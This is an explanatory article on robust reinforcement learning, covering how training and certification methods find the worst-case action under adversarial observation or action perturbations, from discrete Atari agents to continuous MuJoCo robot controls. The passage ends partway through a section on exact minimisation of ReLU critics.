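# Worst-case search in robust reinforcement learning, from discrete actions to continuous controls

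## Agents, adversaries and the worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Robust reinforcement learning adds an opponent, so that the agent learns to do well even when a person or a faulty sensor corrupts what it observes or does. Many training methods must repeatedly find the worst outcome the opponent could cause. When there are only a few possible actions, they can try each one. They can't do this when actions vary continuously, as a robot's joint torques do, so researchers have proposed several substitutes, including gradient search, learned adversaries, guaranteed bounds and random sampling.

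### States, actions and values

At each time step, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. For a simulated walking robot, the state lists joint angles and velocities, the action lists motor torques, and the reward is mostly forward speed. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The standard goal, as given in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

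The function V(s) is the agent's expected discounted reward from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. A critic is a learned estimate of Q, usually a neural network.

An algorithm cannot play every episode out from every state, so it learns values from other values. The Bellman operator computes a new estimate from the reward just received and the old estimate for the next state:

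new Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Where chance plays a part, the target is an average over next states and actions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot takes a step that earns a reward of 1. From there it can keep walking, which the critic values at 10, or lock its knee, which the critic values at 4. Under the policy, the robot keeps walking, so the target for the step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the critic had valued the step at 8, a learning rate of 0.1 moves that value to 8.2.

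If an adversary can make the robot lock its knee, the correct target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Here 4 is the lowest value the adversary can cause, and it replaces the value of the intended action. This substitution is the inner minimum, and robust training repeats it at every update.

### Buttons and torques

How hard that minimum is to find depends on the agent's design. A value-based agent such as DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm for Atari games, has a single network with one output per action. From the screen image, the network estimates a value for each of up to 18 joystick commands. The agent takes the command with the highest value, and finding the lowest is no more work.

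An actor-critic agent has two networks. The policy network, or actor, maps the observation to a vector of real numbers, one torque per joint, and the critic scores that vector. The critic gives a value only for the vector it receives, so there is no row of outputs to scan for the values of different actions.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) outputs a single torque vector per state and learns a critic Q(s, a). PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual choice in robustness experiments on simulated robots, outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, samples its torques from that distribution, and learns only V(s). In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain that an attack that minimises V over false observations finds a state that would be bad to be in, which is different from an observation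 that provokes a bad action. Anyone who wants the worst-case action of a PPO agent has to train a separate Q function.

### Attacks on what the agent sees and on what it does

In an observation attack, the adversary falsifies the agent's input. The true state is s, but the agent sees ŝ and acts on it, and the environment continues from s. For example, a wrong GPS reading does not move a car, but it can cause the car to steer into a wall. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) makes explicit that the attacker changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards, so all the damage comes through the agent's own decisions. The attack budget ε limits the falsification. Usually, the adversary may shift each number in the observation by at most ε, so ŝ lies in a small box around s (an ℓ∞ ball). In the robot experiments, ε applies to normalised observations,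 not to radians or metres.

In an action attack, the adversary changes the agent's output rather than its input. It adds up to ε to each torque, or replaces the whole action, before the motors carry it out.

Researchers developed these two lines of work separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that they are essentially the same, because in both the environment receives actions from a policy other than the one the agent learned. The adversary effectively chooses which altered policy to impose, from those its budget allows.

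### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard formal model of observation attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes the loop above using states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) of false observations that the adversary may show in state s. In a robust Markov decision process, the opponent instead alters the transition probabilities, which suits changes in, say, a robot's mass.

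For a fixed agent in an SA-MDP, repeatedly applying a Bellman operator that includes a minimum over B(s) converges to the agent's value under the strongest attack. Finding the best agent is harder. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but an SA-MDP may not. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which the adversary can disguise each state so that the ordinarily optimal policy always picks the wrong action and earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and keeps collecting rewards. In some SA-MDPs, no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another.

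Memory helps an agent withstand an adversary that alters its observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested an agent in a small grid world with traps. They stored its values exactly in a table to rule out neural network error as a cause of failure. An adversary that could shift the agent's perceived position by one cell repeatedly drove it into a trap. Against the same adversary, a controller with eight memory states earned close to the full reward.

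Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a general upper bound on the loss from the strongest attack, equal to a constant times the largest change that a false observation can make to the agent's action distribution. The change is measured by total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for ones that never overlap). Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant to 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000. Discounted returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200, and the bound is informative only when the distance stays below 0.01. The bound is a decent reason to train agents whose actions change little under false observations, but it is nearly useless as an estimate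 of the worst case, so the minimum return still has to be computed.

### The reachable set

Call the actions that an adversary can cause in state s, within its budget, the reachable set R(s). Both kinds of attack then pose the same problem:

minimise Q(s, a) over all actions a in R(s)

This expression uses the true state. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can look up that state even though the agent cannot. The two attacks differ in the set.

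In an action attack, the reachable set is known in advance. Suppose a robot with three joints chooses torques (0.5, −0.2, 0.95), its motors accept values from −1 to 1, and the adversary can change each torque by at most ε = 0.1. The reachable set is then a box that runs from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first joint, from −0.3 to −0.1 on the second, and from 0.85 to 1 on the third, where the upper bound is the motor limit. If the adversary can replace the action entirely, the set is the full range of the motors.

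For an observation attack, the budget describes a box of observations, and the set of actions is whatever the policy network makes of that box:

R(s) = { π(ŝ) : every entry of ŝ is within ε of the same entry of s }

Even for a simple policy, the separate range of each torque does not show which combinations an adversary can reach. Suppose a policy reads two observations x and y, both truly 0, and outputs the torques 2x + y and x − y. An adversary that can change each observation by up to 0.1 can push the first torque to 0.3 or the second to 0.2, but not both at once. The first reaches 0.3 only when x = y = 0.1, which makes the second 0. The reachable pairs of torques form a slanted parallelogram inside the box defined by the two separate ranges. A real policy network transforms the box of observations through several nonlinear layers, so its reachable set has no simple formula. Sun and colleagues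 prove that the corresponding set of altered policies is connected and compact, so a worst case does exist, but they note that the set is hard to compute.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, define the set as all actions that the policy might draw after some allowed false observation. Taken literally, this is too broad for a Gaussian policy, which can draw any torque with some tiny probability. The definition is useful when the action *a* means the policy's mean output.

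The result also depends on which critic scores the actions. An ordinary critic estimates returns without later interference, so minimising it gives the action that looks worst if the attack stops after this step. An adversary that plans ahead may prefer a push that does little immediate harm but leaves the robot where a later push will topple it. An adversary-aware critic includes future attacks in its values, so a one-step minimum accounts for them. The worst-case action is the one that minimises this second critic. Because the critic's training targets contain the same minimum, errors in the search also affect the values used in the next search.

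### The simulated robots

Most of the evidence on continuous controls comes from a few locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation maintains the current versions, and the dimensions below come from its documentation pages for *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*. The budgets come from Zhang and colleagues' two papers with PPO agents.

| Task | Body | Torques per action | Range of each torque | Numbers observed | Usual ε |
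|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, in a plane | 3 | −1 to 1 | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | two legs, in a plane | 6 | −1 to 1 | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, in a plane | 6 | −1 to 1 | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant | four legs | 8 | −1 to 1 | 105 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | two legs, two arms | 17 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 348 | 0.075 |

Older papers list 111 observations for Ant and 376 for Humanoid; the current version leaves out entries that were always zero. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The robot gets reward for moving forward and loses a little for large torques, and all of these robots except HalfCheetah also get a bonus for each step in which they stay upright. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early. Running backwards gives negative reward, so a HalfCheetah score below zero usually means that the robot has gone backwards.

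### The attacks used as tests

Nobody can compute the true worst case for these robots, so researchers attack a finished agent with the best adversaries they have and report the return that survives. Five observation attacks recur:

- Random noise draws the false observation uniformly from the allowed box.
- Maximal action difference (MaxDiff, or MAD) looks for the observation that changes the agent's action distribution most, whether or not the new action is a bad one.
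- Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a fresh critic for the finished agent, smooths it so that tiny changes of action do not swing its estimates, and follows its gradient to an observation that provokes a low-value action.
- SA-RL trains a second network by reinforcement learning to output the perturbation itself, with the agent's loss as its reward.
- PA-AD trains a network to choose the harmful action, then uses gradients through the agent's policy to find an observation that brings the agent close to it.

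Random noise, MaxDiff and PA-AD were all still in service in November 2026, in the experiments of *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026). Sun and colleagues ran all five against PPO agents with no defence. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Task | No attack | Random | MaxDiff | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
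| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Random noise barely affects Ant, so an agent tested only with noise would seem robust. The two attacks on the right are much stronger because they plan ahead. MaxDiff treats each step separately, and RS uses a critic that estimates future reward but assumes the agent will act undisturbed from the next step on. Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that attacking a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's action is the false observation and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any standard algorithm can therefore train the adversary over whole episodes, and the adversary will learn to accept slightly less damage now for more later. In their runs on Ant and HalfCheetah,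 RS made the robot stall with a small positive score, while the learned adversary made it move in the opposite direction.

A learned attack gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case can be. Zhang and colleagues' SA-PPO, a PPO agent trained to keep its actions steady under false observations, earned a reward of 2,511 on Ant under the SA-RL attack. When Sun and colleagues attacked it using PA-AD with the same budget, its reward fell to −1,296. Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another, so testing with only a few attackers can make an agent look more robust than it is. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, whereas earlier work typically used between 30 and 200.

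## How discrete-action methods check every action

Scanning every action in a finite list is certain to find the lowest value, while an attack on a simulated robot may miss it. Several robust methods depend on this scan, either during training or each time the agent acts.

### An adversary that sometimes takes over

The simplest case is an action attack in which the adversary takes control with a fixed probability, a model that Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced in 2019. The environment carries out the agent's action with probability 1 − ρ and the adversary's choice with probability ρ. The reachable set is the whole action list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the Bellman equation for the best policy in this setting:

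V(s) = (1 − ρ) max Q(s, a) + ρ min Q(s, a)

Both the maximum and the minimum run over all actions. Suppose three actions have values 10, 8 and 2, and ρ = 0.1. Then V = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The agent still picks the action worth 10 in this state, but the lower V can change its choice one step earlier. If a second state has actions worth 9.5, 9.4 and 9, then its V = 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.45. An ordinary agent would choose the first state because its best action is worth more, but a robust agent chooses the second because losing control there lowers the value only slightly.

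This adversary is easier to handle than one that falsifies observations. The agent sees the true state, and Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy always exists. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can compute that policy by working backwards from the last step of an episode, scanning the action list once for each state and step.

Their algorithm ARRLC (Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates) handles the case where those quantities are unknown. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every action's value. The agent takes the action with the highest upper estimate, and with probability ρ the simulator substitutes the action with the lowest lower estimate. Both players therefore try actions with little data so far. The gap between the two estimates at the starting state is a certificate because, with high probability, the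 current policy falls short of the best one by no more than this gap.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the steps per episode and K the number of episodes. ARRLC's regret, its total shortfall against the best robust policy, grows as √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithms and a lower-order term. The number of episodes it needs to get within a small distance d of the optimum grows as SAH³/d². Doubling the number of actions therefore doubles the episodes needed and raises the regret by about 41%. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same lower bounds up to logarithms, so this kind of robustness needs almost no extra data. Nash-VI, a general algorithm for two-player games, has a sample bound that is larger by a factor equal to the number of actions the adversary has. Liu and colleagues also analyse a version that stores no model of the environment. Its sample bound contains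 H⁵ instead of H³, which makes it 10,000 times larger for their 100-step episodes.

The experiments used two small problems, a 48-cell grid with a cliff along one edge and a pendulum balanced on a cart. ARRLC, trained with ρ = 0.2, generally collected much more reward than a non-robust counterpart when random actions or one fixed bad action, such as a constant push to the left, replaced some of the chosen actions. These replacements resemble faulty motors more than the worst-case opponent in the equation.

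### The worst-attack Bellman operator

An adversary that only falsifies observations usually cannot bring about every action. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, restrict the minimum accordingly. Their method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), uses what they call the worst-attack Bellman operator. For a fixed policy π it computes

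new Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ min Q(s′, a′) ], with the minimum over a′ in R(s′)

where E denotes the average over next states and R(s′) is the reachable set. Like the SA-MDP operator, it converges to the policy's value under the strongest attack. Liang and colleagues' proof depends on a simple fact about minima. If two critics differ by at most 5 everywhere, their minima over the same set also differ by at most 5. The update multiplies that difference by γ, so at γ = 0.9 the critics are at most 4.5 apart after one update and 4.05 after two. Every starting critic ends up at the same values. An operator that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction. The argument needs both minima to run over the same set, which they do as long as the policy stays fixed.

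WocaR-RL finds the reachable set with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through a network layer by layer. This gives a lower and an upper bound on each output that hold for every false observation in the box. The outputs are action probabilities for a policy network and action values for a DQN agent. An action enters the set if its upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action. Suppose the value of "left" lies between 9 and 11, "right" between 7 and 9.5, and "jump" between 1 and 3. "Right" might have a higher value than "left", because 9.5 is more than 9, but "jump" cannot, so the set contains only "left" and "right". If the worst-attack critic gives "left" a value of 6 and "right" a value of 3, the update uses the lower value, 3.

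The bounds are loose, so the set may contain actions that no single false observation would trigger. Extra actions can only lower the minimum, so if the critic is accurate, the minimum is a guaranteed lower bound on the worst case. Checking every action preserves this guarantee. A search that missed "right" would return 6, and training on that value would make the critic underestimate the harm from attacks.

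In the Atari version, WocaR-DQN, one network learns ordinary values, another learns worst-attack values, and a third chooses actions using targets that mix the two. Computing the bounds takes a constant multiple of the time of a normal forward pass. Finding the minimum then takes one pass of the critic and a scan of its outputs. After training, the agent needs only one ordinary forward pass per decision. (With continuous actions, WocaR-RL has to replace the scan with gradient descent.)

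A second scan sets the state importance weight:

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The weight is the highest action value minus the lowest, taken over the full action list, including actions the adversary cannot reach. It multiplies a penalty on changes in the network's output under false observations, so training puts the most emphasis on states where a mistake would do the most harm. Action values of 10, 8 and 2 give a weight of 8, while 9.5, 9.4 and 9 give 0.5. In the highest-weighted Pong frame that Liang and colleagues show, the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

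They compared WocaR-DQN with two earlier defences. SA-DQN is the Atari counterpart of SA-PPO. RADIAL-DQN, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, penalises overlap between the bounds on different actions' values. The last four columns give average returns under the PA-AD attack, with a budget of 3/255 of the pixel range:

| Game | WocaR-DQN, no attack | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
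|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −19.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 31.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,220 | 102 | 489 | 508 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 44,156 | 203 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

In 2022 these were the best results on all four games, although the attack still cut the RoadRunner score by more than 80%. Training took about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN. The protection did not extend to larger budgets. When Sun and Zheng raised the budget to 15/255 in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), WocaR-DQN lost every point in Pong. It kept about 21 points in Freeway, but only because the agent had learned to move forward whatever was on the screen. Sun and Zheng suspect that interval bounds become too loose at that budget.

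### Certificates for each action

Bounds can also protect an agent after training. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes CARRL, which adds a decision rule to a trained DQN. The agent receives a false observation ŝ, but the true state lies within a known distance ε of it. For each action, CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on the action's value across all those possible states. It then takes the action with the highest bound.

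Computing the exact minimum for even one action is NP-complete, and Everett and colleagues judge it too slow for real-time control. CARRL instead minimises a linear lower bound on the network's output, which is easy to do over a box. Each neuron in the network outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Where the input's sign is uncertain, CARRL encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines, and these lines give the bound for the whole network. Suppose the bound for one action is 3x − 2y + 5, the observation is x = y = 1, and ε = 0.1. The bound equals 6 at the observation. In the worst true state, x is lower by 0.1 and y is higher by 0.1, so the bound falls to 6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 5.5. CARRL repeats this calculation for every action at every decision.

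If it also computes upper bounds, it can certify the choice. If the chosen action is worth at least 5.5 and no action is worth more than 7, the agent loses at most 1.5 relative to the best action for the true state. This guarantee is only as reliable as the network's values, because it accounts for false observations but not for training errors.

On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, random noise cut a DQN's average from 199 steps to 141. CARRL raised it to 180, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the first paper on the method. The noise reached 0.25, beyond the ε of 0.05 that CARRL assumed, so the certificate wasn't valid and the improvement came from extra caution.

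Liang and colleagues object that such bounds cover only one decision at a time. An action that looks safe now can still lead to a state where the next attack is devastating, so checking for this requires following whole sequences of actions. Oikarinen and colleagues define the Absolute Worst-Case Reward as the lowest return over every action sequence that the bounds allow. With two reachable actions at each of 20 decisions, there are more than a million sequences.

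The Greedy Worst-Case Reward of Oikarinen and colleagues follows just one sequence of actions. At each step it uses the bounds to find the reachable actions, takes the one with the lowest value, and adds the reward to a running total. The computation grows linearly with episode length. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on a short stretch of Freeway, where the agent had to score once within 80 frames. The measures agreed on every episode at three of the five budgets tested. At the other two, they agreed on 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure overestimated the worst-case reward on the remaining three.

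The greedy measure uses ordinary action values, so it can miss an attack whose harm builds over several steps, while loose bounds can make it too pessimistic. On RoadRunner with a budget of 1/255, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps along the network's gradient and stays within the budget. Its Greedy Worst-Case Reward was 0, which doesn't show whether PGD missed a far more damaging attack or the bounds admitted actions that no attack could cause. RADIAL-DQN scored about 45,000 on both measures, which is much stronger evidence of robustness at that budget.

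CROP, a certification framework from 2022, also searches over sequences. It enumerates the action changes that false observations could cause and derives a certified lower bound on the return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies lower bounds on a risk-sensitive measure of return. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the bounds, most clearly under stronger perturbations, but too much caution eventually lowered them.

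### Searching the possible true states

CARRL applies its worst-case rule only when the agent acts. Sun and Zheng use the same rule during training too, in a method called belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. For each action, the agent finds the lowest value over all the true states that could lie behind its observation. It then picks the action for which this lowest value is highest. The training target has the same form:

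target = r + γ max over a′ of [ min over m in M of Q(m, a′) ]

M is the agent's belief, the set of states consistent with everything it has observed and done. Without memory, M would be the whole box around the observation, and the worst state in it could be up to 2ε from the true one. The agent's history rules out some of these states. Suppose an agent in a corridor must be in cell 3 or 4 and steps right, so it must now be in cell 4 or 5. It then observes cell 6. The adversary can shift the observation by at most one cell, so the true cell must be 5, 6 or 7, and only cell 5 is consistent with both the observation and the history.

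The contraction argument for WocaR-RL does not apply to pessimistic Q-learning. There the policy comes from the current Q-function, so each update changes both the policy and the adversary's best reply. Sun and Zheng point out that the values may never converge. They bound the eventual loss relative to an optimal, unattacked agent by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² times a quantity proportional to ε. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,900, so the bound mainly shows that the loss vanishes as ε shrinks.

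In tests on a grid with continuous positions, the full method scored 176 under a PGD attack with a large budget of 0.5, while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN both scored below zero. The agent needed both the worst-case rule and the belief, since the rule alone scored −71 and the belief alone scored 46. In Pong, a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images, supplied the candidate states. Almost all of the protection there came from cleaning the image. Under PA-AD at 15/255, denoising alone scored 18.8 and the full method 19.3, while the worst-case rule alone lost every point. Each of these scores is an average over only ten episodes.

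The method uses the worst case in both the training target and the rule for acting. In November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separated the two. Its variant, PB-GT, collects training data under attack with the worst-case rule but learns from the ordinary target. It acts greedily, taking the action with the highest value at the observed state. The experimenters ran each trained Q-function with both rules for acting.

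The test environments were a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of 10 for finding gold, −10 for hitting a bomb and −1 for any other step, and a continuous version of that grid. The worst-case column gives the lowest return across 21 learned attackers and the no-attack case, averaged over 500 training runs. The last column gives results against an attacker that searches against the agent's own decision rule, and covers only five runs.

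| Training target | Rule for acting | Small grid, no attack | Small grid, worst case | Continuous grid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | −687 | −744 | 0.8 |
| Worst-case | Greedy | −15 | −976 | −15.4 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | −732 | −848 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.5 | −950 | −17.0 |

Most of the protection came from the rule for choosing actions. With the worst-case target, switching from greedy to worst-case action selection improved the worst return in 90% of runs on the small grid. The worst-case target added a smaller gain there and no measurable gain on the continuous grid. PB-GT, the bottom row, did about as well under attack as plain Q-learning, whose worst case averaged −969 on the small grid.

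On CartPole, the experimenters took ordinary DQN weights and replaced only the greedy rule for choosing actions. The agent kept the full score of 500 under random noise and under a random search for bad observations, compared with averages of about 291 and 300, respectively, under the greedy rule.

On the small grid, caution also lowered reward sharply when there was no attacker. Plain Q-learning earned 7.4, while the full pessimistic method earned −687. The belief still held three or four cells on average, often including one next to the bomb, and about 70% of episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. In more than half of the runs, the pessimistic agent did worse with no attacker than against any of the 21 attackers. The budget of one cell is large on such a small map. The loss without an attack was mild on the continuous grid and absent on CartPole.

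The rule also slows every decision, because the agent must update its belief and evaluate all its actions at each candidate state. Decisions took 6.8 times as long as a greedy agent's on the small grid, 2.3 times on the continuous grid and 34 times on CartPole, where they still took only about a millisecond. The search was exact only on the small grid. On the continuous grid the agent checked 9 candidate states, and on CartPole it checked 16, using two values for each of the four observed numbers. Using three values for each would have meant checking 81 states, and a worse state could still lie between them.

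## Why checking every action fails for continuous controls

The number of torque combinations grows in the same way as the number of candidate states on CartPole. Rounding each torque to a few levels gives a finite list of actions, so the discrete methods still apply in principle. But the list is too long for most robots, the critic has to score its entries one at a time, and the worst action can lie between them. Minimising the critic exactly, without a list, is NP-hard.

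### The number of combinations

With k levels per joint and d joints, there are k^d actions. Eleven levels give steps of 0.2 for torques between −1 and 1, or 0.08 for Humanoid's narrower range. Training repeats the search for every transition in every update, so a million updates of 256 transitions each would require 256 million searches. The last column is based on a generous rate of a billion critic evaluations per second.

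| Task | Torques | Actions at 11 levels | Evaluations during training | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1,331 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 6 minutes |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 6 | 1,771,561 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 days |
| Ant | 8 | about 214 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 years |
| Humanoid | 17 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 billion years |

So the number of actions alone does not rule out checking every action in Hopper. A finer grid, with 101 levels per joint, has about a million actions, and checking them all would take three days. In Ant, even the coarse grid of 11 levels per joint has too many actions to check, and each additional joint multiplies that number by 11.

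Medical researchers have encountered the same growth with far fewer levels per setting. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) divided six hospital ventilator settings into ranges defined by clinicians, which produced 26,880 combinations. They made the problem manageable by keeping only the 1,870 combinations that occur in patient records and by using a critic that adds up a separate value for each setting.

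Neither shortcut works well for a worst-case search. Clinicians avoid dangerous combinations, so the records lack the ones an adversary would look for. If the adversary could change each torque independently, an additive critic would make the search trivial, because the adversary could choose the torque with the lowest value for each joint. For Humanoid, that means scanning 17 × 11 = 187 numbers. But such a critic cannot represent interactions between joints, such as a push at the hip that might topple the robot only when the knee isn't braced.

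### Between the grid points

A grid can also miss the worst action. Consider a robot with one joint and, in some fixed state, the critic

Q(a) = a⁴ − a² + 0.2a, for torques a from −1 to 1.

The agent has chosen a = 0.2, and the adversary can replace the action entirely. The true minimum is about −0.396, at a = −0.753. A grid of five points gives these values:

| a | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
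| Q(a) | −0.2 | −0.2875 | 0 | −0.0875 | 0.2 |

The lowest is −0.2875, so the grid understates the possible damage by about 0.109.

How large can this error get? It depends on how steep the critic is and how far an action can be from the grid. Let L be the critic's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in Q per unit of change in the action. Let h be the grid radius, the greatest distance from any allowed action to its nearest grid point. Some grid point g lies within h of the true worst action a*, so Q(g) is at most Q(a*) + Lh. The grid minimum is no higher than Q(g). It is also no lower than the true minimum, because every grid point is itself an allowed action. Therefore

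0 ≤ grid minimum − true minimum ≤ Lh.

The example critic is steepest at a = 1, where its slope is 2.2. The grid points are 0.5 apart, so h = 0.25 and the bound is 2.2 × 0.25 = 0.55, about five times the actual error.

Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, prove the corresponding bound for a maximum. In their problem, the adversary alters the transition probabilities, and the grid replaces the continuous range of actions from which the agent picks the best. The same argument works for a minimum, since minimising Q means maximising −Q. However, a coarse grid over the agent's actions makes the agent underestimate what it can achieve, while a coarse grid over the adversary's actions makes the agent overestimate how safe it is.

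The error then accumulates through the Bellman operator. One update can introduce an error of up to γLh. The next update passes on γ times that error and adds another γLh, and so on. In the limit the total is at most

γLh(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γLh / (1 − γ),

which is also the form of the bound that Lu and colleagues prove. Applied to the example with γ = 0.99, it allows an error of 54, although this critic's values span only about 0.6. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take 2,179 levels for the single joint. For three joints and a critic with the same Lipschitz constant, it would take about 54 billion actions, so Hopper too is out of reach for anyone who wants a guarantee from this bound.

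The bound has two further weaknesses. It assumes a known limit on the steepness of the exact value function, and Lu and colleagues note that continuity alone does not supply one. Measuring the steepness of the learned critic instead is no easy substitute: Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that computing the Lipschitz constant of a network built from ReLU units is NP-hard. (A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.)

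The bound also requires that the adversary can reach every grid point. This is easy to arrange for an action attack. For an observation attack, a grid over the whole box of torques includes combinations that no false observation would produce, and those points can push the minimum below the true worst case.

### A critic without a row of outputs

A continuous-action critic scores only the torques it receives, so every grid action needs its own evaluation. A network with one output per grid action, as in DQN, would score the whole grid in a single pass, but this is practical only for small grids. With 256 units in the last hidden layer, Ant's 214 million actions would require about 55 billion weights in the output layer alone.

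The missing outputs also rule out some training losses. RADIAL-DQN's penalty on overlapping bounds, from Oikarinen and colleagues, is a sum over the alternatives y to the action a that the agent took:

penalty = Σ gap(y) × overlap(y)

Here gap(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) is how much worse the alternative is. The overlap is

overlap(y) = max(0, upper bound of Q(s, y) − lower bound of Q(s, a) + ½ gap(y)),

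where the bounds cover every false observation within the budget. The half-gap is a safety margin: the two ranges must not only separate but stay some distance apart. Weighting by the gap means that a mix-up between two equally good actions costs nothing.

Suppose the agent took "left", which has a value of 10 and a lower bound of 9. "Right" has a value of 8 and an upper bound of 9.5. Its gap is 2 and its overlap is 9.5 − 9 + 1 = 1.5, so it adds 3 to the penalty. "Jump" has a value of 2 and an upper bound of 3. Its gap is 8, but its overlap is 3 − 9 + 4 = −2, which is negative, so it adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the bounds for "left" and "right" apart and leaves "jump" alone.

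On RoadRunner with no attack, the agent scored 44,495 when the margin was half the gap, but only 4,870 when it was three quarters of the gap. The stricter margin seems to have pushed training towards a simple, low-scoring policy.

The obvious way to extend the sum to continuous actions is to integrate over all torques. Oikarinen and colleagues rejected this for several reasons. One is that the chosen action always overlaps with itself, and leaving it out does not change the integral because it is a single point. This objection is weak. An action's gap to itself is zero, so the weighting already removes that term.

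Their other reasons are more serious. Training would have to estimate the integral from random actions, because nobody can compute it exactly in general. The network also has no separate output for each action, so there are no ready-made bounds to compare. With a critic that takes torques as input, an algorithm could compute bounds for one action at a time, but that would take as much computation as the grid. A PPO agent doesn't have such a critic. Its policy assigns a probability density to each action, but for a Gaussian policy that density depends only on the action's distance from the mean, so it doesn't indicate whether the action is harmful. They therefore designed a different loss for PPO, which bounds the probability of the actions the agent took.

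### Exact minimisation is NP-hard

A grid ignores the critic's structure, which an exact solver could exploit. With the state fixed, a ReLU critic is a piecewise linear function of the torques. Within each piece, every unit stays either on or off, so the critic is linear there and linear programming quickly finds the lowest point. A solver can list the pieces, minimise over each, and keep the lowest result.

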